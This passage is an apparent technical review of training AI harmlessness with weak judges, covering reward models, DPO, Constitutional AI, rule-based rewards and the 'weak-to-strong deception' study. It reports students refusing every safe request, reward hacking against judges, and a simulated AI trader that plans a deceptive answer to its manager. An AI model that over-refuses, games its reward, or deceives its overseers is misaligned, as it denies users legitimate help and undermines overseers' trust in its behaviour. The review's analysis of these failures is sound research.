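Some of the shortfall came from the student copying the weak model's errors. When the student was much larger than the weak model, its accuracy on the true labels rose at first, then fell before it had finished one pass through the data, as it began to fit those errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by around 5 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true labels. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped with chess puzzles but not here. Burns and colleagues also report that a training term encouraging students to be confident in their own answers does not work on ChatGPT preference data.

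An extra round of training before the student saw any weak labels worked better. In this step, called generative fine-tuning, the student learned to predict the text of all the conversations and responses in the comparison data, including the responses people had ranked worst. It was not shown which responses people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues think the step makes the relevant features more prominent inside the student and so easier to elicit with weak labels. They also acknowledge that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, in which case the student had help that a weak model could not have given.

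Generative fine-tuning also improves reward models trained on human labels, so the strong ceiling had to be retrained with it too. Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 0.10. If generative fine-tuning raises the student to 63% and the ceiling to 72%, PGR rises to 3/12, or 0.25. Using the old ceiling would give 3/10, or 0.30, which overstates how much of the gap the student has closed. Even with the retrained ceiling, generative fine-tuning and ideal stopping together brought PGR to about 30–40%.

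A more recent experiment on harmlessness data suggests another problem, that there may be hardly any gap to recover. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters supervised reward models with 8 billion. With the Qwen models and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, plain training on the weak labels improved on the weak model by 1.48 percentage points, which tied for the best result of any method in that setting. On another harmlessness dataset, one student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, which is possible only if the weak model was already almost as accurate as the ceiling. For example, a gain of 1.23 points over a gap of 0.08 would produce that figure.

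So a small model trained on enough human labels may not be a weak judge, at least on pairs resembling those it trained on. This does not show whether its students perform well on unfamiliar data.

### How good are inexpensive judges now?

People don't fully agree about harm either, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 92.57% of responses, but most of the responses were harmless, and those are easy to agree on. One annotator marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. The published figures imply that both annotators marked the same 93 responses as harmful, which is 58% of the first annotator's total. Google's Gemini, acting as the judge, agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did.

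Several judges now come close to that level of overall agreement. GPT-4o-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model from 2024, matched human labels on 93% of 200 responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026). In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, a majority vote of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters agreed with people about 94% of the time on average across several languages.

These results and the below-chance figures from 2023 measure different things, so they don't show that the older figures are out of date as a description of inexpensive judges. The LLaMA judges were raw pretrained models choosing between two responses that were often similar. The newer judges had been trained to follow instructions, and they decided whether a single response was safe. The open models in the vote were also about as large as the bigger LLaMA judge or larger, and OpenAI has not published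 the size of GPT-4o-mini. The newer results therefore don't show that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with a written rule is a good pairwise judge.

Judges also agree more when cases are clear. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on responses written by 16 small language models. The two agreed on 75% of responses to one set of harmful requests and 81% on another, and they disagreed often enough to disrupt the ranking of the models. They disagreed most on ambiguous responses, which small models often produce because they write unclearly. A more capable student might write more clearly and so be easier to judge, but it might also be better at giving harmful help that looks harmless.

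### Errors that judges share

The remaining mistakes are systematic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with people on 14 responses, and in 13 of them it judged an unsafe response safe. It missed 11.6% of the 112 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1 of the 88 safe ones.

Lee and colleagues found the same imbalance in Jev. They counted a verdict as confident if Jev gave it a probability of at least 93%. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. They also tested two guard classifiers, which are models trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. They set each classifier's thresholds so that it was unsure at about the same rate as Jev. Llama Guard 3 then confidently passed 10.9% of the harmful responses, and WildGuard passed 12.4%.

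If these judges made their mistakes independently, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about 3 of the 30 responses that Jev missed. It actually missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16. Combining verdicts from several such judges would therefore remove fewer errors than their individual accuracies suggest. A reward model fitted to the verdicts would have the same problem as the one in the violent-verb example, except that here the judges are too lenient.

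Judges may be worse at recognizing refusals than at recognizing harm. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the responses for which Jev was unsure whether the assistant had refused, and GPT-4o-mini classified only 27% to 37% of them correctly. These were deliberately hard cases, so its accuracy on typical responses is probably much higher. But partial refusals are likely to be among the hard cases, and a judge that misclassifies them can't reliably teach a student when to help with part of a request.

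A more capable model won't necessarily notice what a weak judge missed. Lee and colleagues found 10 responses, written by a student late in its training, that Jev had confidently passed but human annotators had marked as harmful. They showed these to several other language models, including frontier models, and none caught more than one. The sample is tiny, and some of the 10 may be debatable, since people often disagree about harm. Still, a student can correct its judge only if it represents the difference the judge overlooked, and even much stronger models showed little sign of representing it on these responses.

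## What happens when a student is optimized against weak harmlessness judgments?

Reinforcement learning makes the student's high-scoring responses more likely. Without a limit, training would push the student towards whichever response scores highest, even if it scores well only because the judge is wrong. Developers therefore add a penalty when the student moves away from its starting point.

### The training objective

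Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the student before this stage, usually after SFT, and $\pi$ the student during training. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over requests $x$. The first term is the average score of the student's responses. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the student may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

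The policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back into the objective, which becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The student can't change $Z(x)$, so it does best by making the divergence zero, which means matching $\pi^*$.

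For any two responses, the optimum multiplies their original odds by an exponential of the score gap:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

### How optimization amplifies the judge's majority view

Suppose a weak judge compares a refusal with an answer to some request and prefers the refusal 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to its verdicts will score the refusal higher than the answer by $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$. Suppose also that the student initially refuses this request 30% of the time, so its odds of refusal are 3 to 7.

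At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies those odds by 3, which gives 9 to 7, or about 56% refusal. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the student refuses more than 99.9% of the time. A student that imitated a weak model with a 75% refusal rate would refuse at that same rate. The right-hand column below shows a judge with the opposite preference.

| Training | Refusal rate if the judge prefers refusal 75% of the time | Refusal rate if the judge prefers refusal 25% of the time |
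|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Optimization, β = 1 | 56% | 12.5% |
| Optimization, β = 0.5 | 79% | 4.5% |
| Optimization, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Imitation of a weak model with the same preference | 75% | 25% |

With a weak enough penalty, optimization turns a modest majority in the judge's preferences into near certainty in the student's behavior. A judge that correctly favors refusing a dangerous request three times out of four can produce a student that almost always refuses it, but if the judge also tends to favor refusing a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process, the student will almost never answer that either. In the first column, the optimized student refuses more often than the imitator once $\beta$ falls below about 0.56.

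Imitation has some of the same effect if the student always gives its more likely kind of response, because a 75% refusal rate then becomes 100%. But optimization changes the probabilities themselves, so the student refuses almost every time even when it samples its responses. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm, takes many small steps towards it.

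### Reaching the same target from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the student can minimize

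$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

When refusal wins 75% of many such verdicts, the average loss is lowest when the expression in the large brackets equals $\ln 3$, with refusal as the preferred response and the answer as the rejected one. This shifts the odds by the same amount as before, so DPO also leads to 56% refusal at $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$.

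With limited data, DPO and training against a reward model can give different results. If each pair of responses has only one hard label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the student favors the preferred response more strongly, so a large student may memorize individual labeling mistakes instead of averaging them out. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but researchers can test it on new pairs before training a student against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how over-optimization would appear under the method and whether a slight drop in performance in one of its experiments was an example.

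### Why the student's own responses matter

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A weak model may not know enough chemistry to write a good response, which would warn against particular combinations and describe the symptoms of exposure. As a judge, it only needs to prefer that warning to a flat refusal, and the student can supply the chemistry. This is the main reason to expect judging to be easier than writing for a weak model, although the LLaMA-7B results from *RLCD* show that a small model can be worse at judging than at writing.

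The judge can reward only what the student writes. The formula for $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's starting probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. Very rare responses are nearly as hard to reach in practice. If the student writes the useful warning once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 responses to the request, there is only about a 0.16% chance that any of them will include it. A student that starts with only flat refusals and dangerous answers won't learn to give partial help, even if the judge would have rewarded it.

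Optimization can also make harmful responses common when they were rare at first. Suppose the student refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and the other 1% of its responses are harmful but worded so innocently that the judge scores them one point above a refusal. The optimum raises their share to 2.7% at $\beta = 1$ and to 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. The judge was right about nearly all of the student's original responses, but optimization shifted the student towards the few it got wrong.

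### Constitutional AI, the first large test

For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers began with a model that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to be harmless. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. The model answered each prompt, criticized its answer according to one of 16 written principles, and revised it. It did this four times for each prompt. For instance, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the first response recommended an app, and the revision said that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.

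The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, even though many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Later revisions kept raising harmlessness scores, but helpfulness scores fell. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's responses to ordinary requests. They wanted this supervised stage to change the student's initial responses in reinforcement learning, so that it would need less exploration to find good ones.

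In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt and a language model chose the better one. A preference model learned from these choices and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the student then trained against it.

Crowdworkers compared the models in open-ended conversations.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised revisions | Better than the model trained only for helpfulness, worse than the one trained on human judgments of both qualities | Lower than both models trained with human feedback |
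| After reinforcement learning on AI judgments | Significantly better than all three of the other models | No great loss during training |

When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting student was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The second stage clearly improved the student, but this doesn't show that judgments teach refusal better than demonstrations do. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model and also used human helpfulness labels and about 965,000 additional prompts. The judge also wasn't weaker than the student. It was a pretrained model, and the labels the researchers checked for calibration came from one with 52 billion parameters, the same size as the largest students.

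The instructions to crowdworkers also affected the comparison with human feedback. In this study, when two responses were equally harmless, workers had to prefer one that explained its objection over one that was evasive. The older human labels came from workers who had only chosen the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasion. The harmlessness score of the model trained on those labels fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because the model had become increasingly evasive. Their own student was almost never evasive, but part of its advantage came from testing both models by a standard that only the student had been trained to meet.

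### Stock moralizing and the strength of labels

Too much training against the AI judgments made students overly harsh about harmful requests or led them to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their responses. Some warmth had presumably helped responses win comparisons, and optimization made it almost universal. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help.

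A judge that wrote out its reasoning usually committed to one response, which pushed the probabilities used as labels close to 0% or 100%. Students trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%.

The optimum explains why clamping could work. In the earlier illustration, a student that starts at 30% refusal ends at 98% when $\beta = 1$ and the judge favours refusal with 99% probability. Clamping the label to 60% reduces the score gap from 4.6 to 0.41, and the student ends at 39%. Clamping doesn't change which response the judge favours, so it weakens the effect of a wrong preference without correcting it.

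### What plain AI feedback damaged

Training a student on a judge's verdicts can make it more harmless but worse at other things. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the judgments of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was probably the more capable model. Evaluators compared the student's responses to 240 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. They also marked whether each response was satisfactory on its own, meaning honest, harmless and useful.

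| Student | Satisfactory responses | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 50% |
| Plain AI feedback, early | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Plain AI feedback, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Plain AI feedback, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid feedback, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, evaluators liked the student's responses better, but fewer of them were satisfactory. The judge had agreed with people on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple-choice questions. It tended to reward detail and style, so the student wrote fuller explanations that contained more mistakes. The number of satisfactory responses fell by only 11 out of 240, but the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

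Over the same 360 steps, the share of toxic responses on a separate test fell from 1.84% to 0.76%, so the training would have looked successful if only harmlessness had been measured.

The hybrid method in the last row checked mathematics and multiple-choice answers against known solutions, which raised the accuracy of those labels to at least 80%. It also added about 1,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had identified a harmful response and the student had rewritten it. The share of satisfactory responses in the safety category rose from 90% before training to 95% with plain feedback and 100% with the hybrid. The category has about 20 prompts, so each increase is a single response. Li and colleagues did not measure whether either student refused more safe requests.

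### Teaching the clear cases first

Some of the damage from unreliable verdicts may depend on when the reward model sees them. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the training pairs into four equal stages. The first uses pairs like those in *RLCD*, with one deliberately harmless and one deliberately harmful response. The next two pair an ordinary response with a deliberately harmless or harmful one. Only the last stage, which pairs two ordinary responses that may differ very little, needs a judge. That judge was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the students had 2, 8 and 32 billion, so this was not weak supervision either.

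GPT-4o then chose between each student's responses and those of its base model. Harmlessness win rates rose from 83% with plain AI feedback to 92% for the 2-billion-parameter student, from 88% to 93% for the 8-billion one, and from 91% to 96% for the largest. Presenting the same pairs from hardest to easiest gave 82% for the 2-billion student and 80% for the 8-billion one, both below plain AI feedback.

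The Bradley–Terry loss has the same minimum whatever the order of the pairs, so this effect must come from how training approaches that minimum. Lin and colleagues suggest that difficult or mislabelled pairs disrupt the model if they come first. Their method also relies less on the judge, because three quarters of the labels follow from how the responses were prompted. Those labels are less reliable when a small model writes the responses. GPT-4o's judgments reversed the assumed order in 11% to 12% of the harmlessness pairs from the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with less than 2% of those from the 32-billion-parameter model.

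These win rates don't measure refusals. A student that refused everything might also beat its base model on harmlessness.

### A reward model that taught refusal of everything

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a student at OpenAI that was optimized against human judgments. After its first round of reinforcement learning, the student had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation.

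The comparison data contained too few low-rated refusals of safe requests, and about three times as many refusals that deserved high ratings. The reward model therefore scored a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. This happened even though the annotators had not mislabelled needless refusals as good and safety data made up only 1% of all the model's comparisons. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a low-ranked refusal to the comparisons for every safe request. A weak judge whose verdicts were all correct could cause the same failure if its pairs rarely compared a needless refusal with an answer.

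Their alternative, rule-based rewards, scores the student's responses directly during training. A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of a response, for example that it apologizes, refuses, sounds judgmental or contains disallowed content. A weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

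$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The weights $w_i$ depend on whether the request calls for a refusal, a gentler response or an answer. The researchers fit them on synthetic responses so that good responses score higher than bad ones. The reward immediately penalizes the student for refusing a safe request.

Human evaluators checked the largest students.

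| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons, after the correction | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even the corrected human data produced a student that refused about one safe request in seven. Rule-based rewards avoided most of those refusals but allowed some unsafe responses.

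*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains models that use tools, adds a similar safeguard by instructing the judge to penalize refusals of harmless tasks and favour helping in borderline cases. In one training run, the judge preferred whichever attempt it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Because the order was random, this bias favoured neither refusing nor helping on average, but random ordering does not correct a judge that prefers refusals wherever they appear.

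### Smaller graders and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader while keeping the student at medium size. Two of the graders were smaller than the student, so weak models were judging a stronger model's responses.

Safety stayed about the same whatever the size of the grader, but the student refused more safe requests when the grader was smaller. The researchers measured how often a flawed response received a higher reward than the ideal one.

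| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Correct answers about statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse | Ranking errors, safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium (same size as the student) | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The weak graders' errors fell mainly on safe requests. For requests that called for refusal, even the extra-small grader's rewards were usually right, so the student still learned to refuse them. For safe requests, the same grader ranked a flawed response first about a third of the time. A student that is rewarded reliably for refusing dangerous requests but inconsistently on safe ones can be expected to refuse too much.

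Refusal style was good with the smallest graders, worse with intermediate ones and good again with the largest. The researchers think the smallest graders mostly encouraged refusing, so the student learned to refuse well. Somewhat better graders taught it to refuse less often but couldn't recognize good style.

A grader with 43.8% accuracy could still support a useful reward, because the reward uses probabilities and the weights are fitted afterwards. On whether a response states an inability to comply, the extra-small grader was 5.6% accurate and the small one 94.4%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if each grader gave the same answer to almost every response and the two gave opposite answers. Even if a grader always favours "yes", a suitable weight can make use of the difference if the grader gives "yes" a slightly higher probability for actual refusals.

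Finding those weights requires knowing which responses should rank higher, and the experiment relied heavily on larger models to supplement the weak graders. The largest model wrote the synthetic responses used to fit the weights, as well as the good responses the student imitated before reinforcement learning. The helpfulness reward also came from a model of the largest size. Using only a weak model would probably cause more over-refusal than this experiment shows.

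With the large grader, the researchers also tested the two kinds of training separately. They summarized each medium-sized student with an F1 score, which is high only if the student both avoids unsafe content and answers safe requests. The score was 89.9 with helpfulness training alone, 92.3 after adding imitation of good responses, 92.2 after adding rule-based rewards instead, and 94.1 with both. Imitation alone improved safety less, while rewards alone led to more over-refusal. The difference between 92.3 and 92.2 is well within the margin of error, so neither method was clearly better by this measure. Both training signals came from a model stronger than the student.

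### Does a larger judge help on other tasks?

More recent experiments on judge size have had conflicting results, and none of them measures refusals. In *RANGER* (2026), a model learns to retrieve information from a graph. Replacing its 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered quality below an existing baseline, but a 128-billion-parameter judge was only marginally better than the 24-billion-parameter one.

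*EvoLM* (2026) found no such advantage for large judges. An 8-billion-parameter student wrote scoring criteria, and a separate judge of between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters applied them. The student trained with the 1.7-billion judge did best, averaging 69.3% on general tasks, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% for those trained with larger judges. The 0.6-billion judge averaged only 22.1% on a test of judging accuracy, yet its student reached 67.9%. Specific criteria may make up for a weak judge, much as simple statements helped OpenAI's graders, but here the more capable student wrote the criteria.

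With prolonged optimization, students can learn to exploit judges of every size tested, including judges larger than themselves. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained students of 4 to 8 billion parameters against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion that gave scores without reasoning first. Most students eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. But when the researchers evaluated the students with a much larger judge, which served as their gold standard, all of them showed severe reward hacking, meaning high scores without matching quality.

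Small judges don't always err in the same direction. The smallest judge in *RANGER* gave the most generous scores, whereas OpenAI's smaller graders led students to refuse too much. A student trained on overgenerous harmlessness scores would be more likely to comply with harmful requests, so developers can't assume that a weak judge will make a student too cautious.

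## Do students behave well only where the weak judge is competent?

A weak judge with systematic errors could produce a student that behaves sensibly on most requests but badly on the kinds the judge gets wrong. The judge's ratings would not reveal the bad behavior, because the judge would rate it highly. Yang and colleagues call this pattern weak-to-strong deception and looked for it in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (ICLR 2025).

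Their results rule out the most literal version of the worry, that a student can be right only where its judge is. In their reward-modeling experiments, most students picked the less harmful of two responses more often than their judge did, so these students must have been right on some pairs the judge got wrong. It is less clear where a student's performance declines when something else in its training competes with harmlessness.

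### What each model knows

Yang and colleagues count a model as knowing which response in a test pair is less harmful if its confidence in that response is at least 75%. They apply this test to the weak judge and the stronger model. For the stronger model, they use the strong ceiling instead of the student, so both measurements come from models that learned from correct labels.

| Region | Weak judge's confidence | Strong ceiling's confidence | Order in which a student should lose pairs |
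|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows | Below 75% | Below 75% | First |
| Only the weak judge knows | 75% or more | Below 75% | Second |
| Both know | 75% or more | 75% or more | Third |
| Only the strong ceiling knows | Below 75% | 75% or more | Last |

The last column gives their view of how a well-behaved student should respond to a competing objective. It should lose accuracy first on the pairs it was already unsure about and last on the pairs that only the stronger model gets right, because those pairs are the main benefit of weak-to-strong training and the judge can't detect a failure there. The study is about this last group, the strong-only region.

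A judge that is 70% confident in the correct response counts as not knowing, although the label it passes on is right.

### Adding a competing objective

The experiments use CAI-Harmless, a dataset of requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Yang and colleagues took three sets of 4,000 examples from it. They trained the weak judge and the strong ceiling on the first set with correct labels, had the judge label the second set for the student, and tested every model on the third.

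They trained students under three conditions:

- **No conflict.** The student learns only from the weak judge's harmlessness labels.
- **Explicit conflict.** The student also receives a reward for favouring the harmful response whenever it already does so. A weight $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets the size of this reward.
- **Conflict with helpfulness.** The student also learns from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs about helpfulness. This is the most realistic condition, since developers usually want both qualities.

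The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The first experiments used them as reward models and trained the student on the judge's confidence in each label. Later experiments added Mistral-7B and used SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. In these, the student's training data showed only which response the judge preferred. The student also went through SFT on the preferred responses before preference optimization, so it received both kinds of training. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiments with DPO, and ran SimPO on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B.

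### Counting where the losses fall

Call a pair lost if the student gets it right when trained without the conflict and wrong when trained with it. The deception score is the share of lost pairs that fall in the strong-only region:

$$\text{deception score} = \frac{\text{lost pairs that only the strong ceiling knows}}{\text{all lost pairs}}$$

In an invented example, a student gets 2,800 of the 4,000 test pairs right without the conflict, but gets 200 of those wrong with it.

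| Region | Right without the conflict | Lost with the conflict | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know | 700 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Only the weak judge knows | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Only the strong ceiling knows | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Neither knows | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

The deception score is 90 out of 200, or 0.45. A student that lost only 20 pairs, nine of them in the strong-only region, would have the same score, because the score measures the share of lost pairs in that region rather than the total number lost. It also ignores pairs that the student gets right only when the conflict is present.

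Yang and colleagues expect no losses in that region, so they treat any positive score as evidence of the phenomenon. That seems too strict. The region holds 1,000 of the 2,800 pairs in the example, so losses scattered at random would give a score of about 0.36. Training the same model twice can also change the result on some close pairs, and the researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so some lost pairs are probably noise.

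The example student also loses pairs about as often when the strong ceiling judges them correctly as when neither model does. It does badly wherever the judge is weak, almost regardless of the stronger model's ability. The deception score alone can't distinguish this student from one that specifically loses pairs it could judge correctly but the weak judge can't.

### What the scores were

All the deception scores for reward models were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the judge. For a given judge, the score rose as the student became more capable, and for a given student, it fell as the judge became more capable. SimPO, DPO and the Llama models showed the same pattern. The Llama results included a comparison between two models of the same size but different capability, which suggests that size alone isn't responsible. Moving the confidence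 threshold to 70%, 80% or 85% changed the scores slightly but not the pattern. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.25 lowered the scores.

The measure itself produces part of this pattern. If a very weak judge is confidently right on only a tenth of the pairs, almost all the pairs the strong ceiling gets right are in the strong-only region, so a large share of any losses will tend to fall there.

Under SimPO, many students did not surpass their judges. Those that learned from the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their judges on harmlessness, and better judges did not consistently lead to gains. The SimPO scores therefore often show where a student no better than its judge fell further behind.

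### Does "deception" describe the losses?

Yang and colleagues ask whether strong models "might deliberately make mistakes", and their ethics statement describes the students' misaligned behaviour as intentional. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use "deliberately" more narrowly in *When Agents Collude*. They define strategic deception as deliberately inducing a false belief in someone to achieve an objective, and distinguish it from misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ from the intended ones. In their simulation, an AI trader acts on a tip about a merger. When the manager asks whether it knew in advance, it writes in its private reasoning that it needs "to formulate a deceptive response", then attributes the trade to its algorithms.

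Nothing like this happens in the harmlessness experiments. The weak judge labels its 4,000 pairs before the student trains on them and never sees the student's choices, so the student cannot mislead it. A high score could still be a warning about future systems, but it is evidence about where errors occur, and errors can concentrate in the judge's blind spots for several reasons that don't involve intent.

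One is that the student was barely right there to begin with. In the case that Yang and colleagues present as an example of deception, a user asks how to steal electricity from a utility company. One response lists methods, and the other suggests assistance programs and legal alternatives. These were the models' levels of confidence in the second response:

| Model | Confidence in the harmless response |
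|---|---|
| Weak judge (GPT-2) | 43% |
| Strong ceiling (Mistral-7B) | 99% |
| Student without the conflict | 53% |
| Student with the helpfulness conflict | 30% |

The weak labels had left the student at 53%, almost undecided, on a pair that was easy for its strong ceiling. The drop from 53% to 30% is a shift of 0.97 in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The same shift would take a student from 75% to 53%, which still counts as correct. So helpfulness training could push every pair equally hard and flip mainly the ones the student had learned least firmly, which are likely to be the ones its judge was unsure about.

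The explicit conflict produces losses in the blind spot even more directly. Suppose the weak judge gives the correct response a probability of $q$, and the student gives it a probability of $p$, below 0.5. For that pair, the reward-modeling loss is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)-\alpha\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that minimum lies below 0.5 whenever $q$ is below 0.75. A student that starts on the wrong side of such a pair is therefore pulled towards a point that is still on the wrong side. If $q$ is above 0.75, the loss keeps falling until the student crosses to the correct side. The dividing line happens to be the same 75% that the researchers use to decide what the judge knows. The training objective itself thus holds errors in place on pairs that the judge doesn't know and lets the student correct them on pairs that it does. A student that generalizes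 from its training pairs will show the same pattern on the test set.

SimPO has a similar problem. When the judge chooses correctly, the main loss outweighs the extra reward and moves the student back towards the correct response, but when the judge chooses wrongly, both terms push the student towards the harmful response.

### The case that stronger students are more prone to it

Yang and colleagues propose that the student detects the limits of its judge's knowledge. In their example, the judge doesn't recognize amphetamine as a drug, and the student might infer that the judge won't recognize methamphetamine either. A reward model could detect these limits from the judge's confidence in each label. The SimPO students never saw confidence levels, so the researchers suggest that these students inferred the limits from which of the judge's choices were right.

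They also considered a simpler reason for the rising scores. A more capable model knows more, so its strong-only region is larger and more losses will fall in it by chance. To test this, they used GPT-2 XL as the judge and compared how fast the score and the region grew as the student became more capable. The score grew faster, especially under the explicit conflict. They conclude that the scores probably rise mainly because stronger models tend to deceive more.

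That conclusion doesn't follow if "faster" means more percentage points. Suppose the judge doesn't know half of the test pairs, and all losses are spread evenly across that half. If the strong ceiling knows 40% of those pairs, the strong-only region is 20% of the test set and the deception score is 0.40. If a better ceiling knows 80% of them, the region is 40% of the test set and the score is 0.80. The score has risen by 40 points and the region by only 20, even though the student treats the pairs it knows the same as the rest of that half. Since both figures doubled, a score that more than doubled would have been better evidence. Even that evidence would be limited, because the main experiments included only three models larger than GPT-2 XL, each trained once per condition.

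Comparing the rate of loss within each region would be a more direct test. If students lose a larger share of the strong-only region than of the region that neither model knows, the stronger model's knowledge is making things worse. Yang and colleagues show that losses become concentrated in the strong-only region as students improve, but this would also happen if that region gained pairs that neither model used to know.

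They are more cautious about students trained without any conflict. For these students, they take the pairs that the strong ceiling gets right and the student gets wrong, and calculate the share in the strong-only region. This share also rises with the capability gap, which could mean that students deceive their judges spontaneously. But a more capable model can also correctly judge more of the pairs that the weak judge mislabels, so ordinary imitation of bad labels would produce the same rise. The researchers "cannot fully disentangle" the two explanations. The LessWrong post that compares weak labels to a textbook with typos gives another reason to expect more errors from stronger students, because they are better able to learn their supervisor's mistakes.

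### Removing bad labels and adding an intermediate model

If the student learns the judge's limits from its mistakes, removing the mistakes should help. Yang and colleagues tested this in the helpfulness condition. They kept only pairs for which the judge had at least 75% confidence in the correct response, and reduced the number of helpfulness pairs to match. The deception scores did not improve. (Giving less weight to labels that the judge was unsure about, a related idea, also had limited effect.)

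The researchers take this as a sign of a deeper mechanism. Perhaps the student infers what the judge is good at from the kinds of examples that remain. The result is evidence that wrong labels aren't the whole explanation. But the filter also removes every harmlessness label from the judge's blind spot, so nothing in the student's training counters the helpfulness data there. Missing labels could therefore cause losses in the same place as wrong labels.

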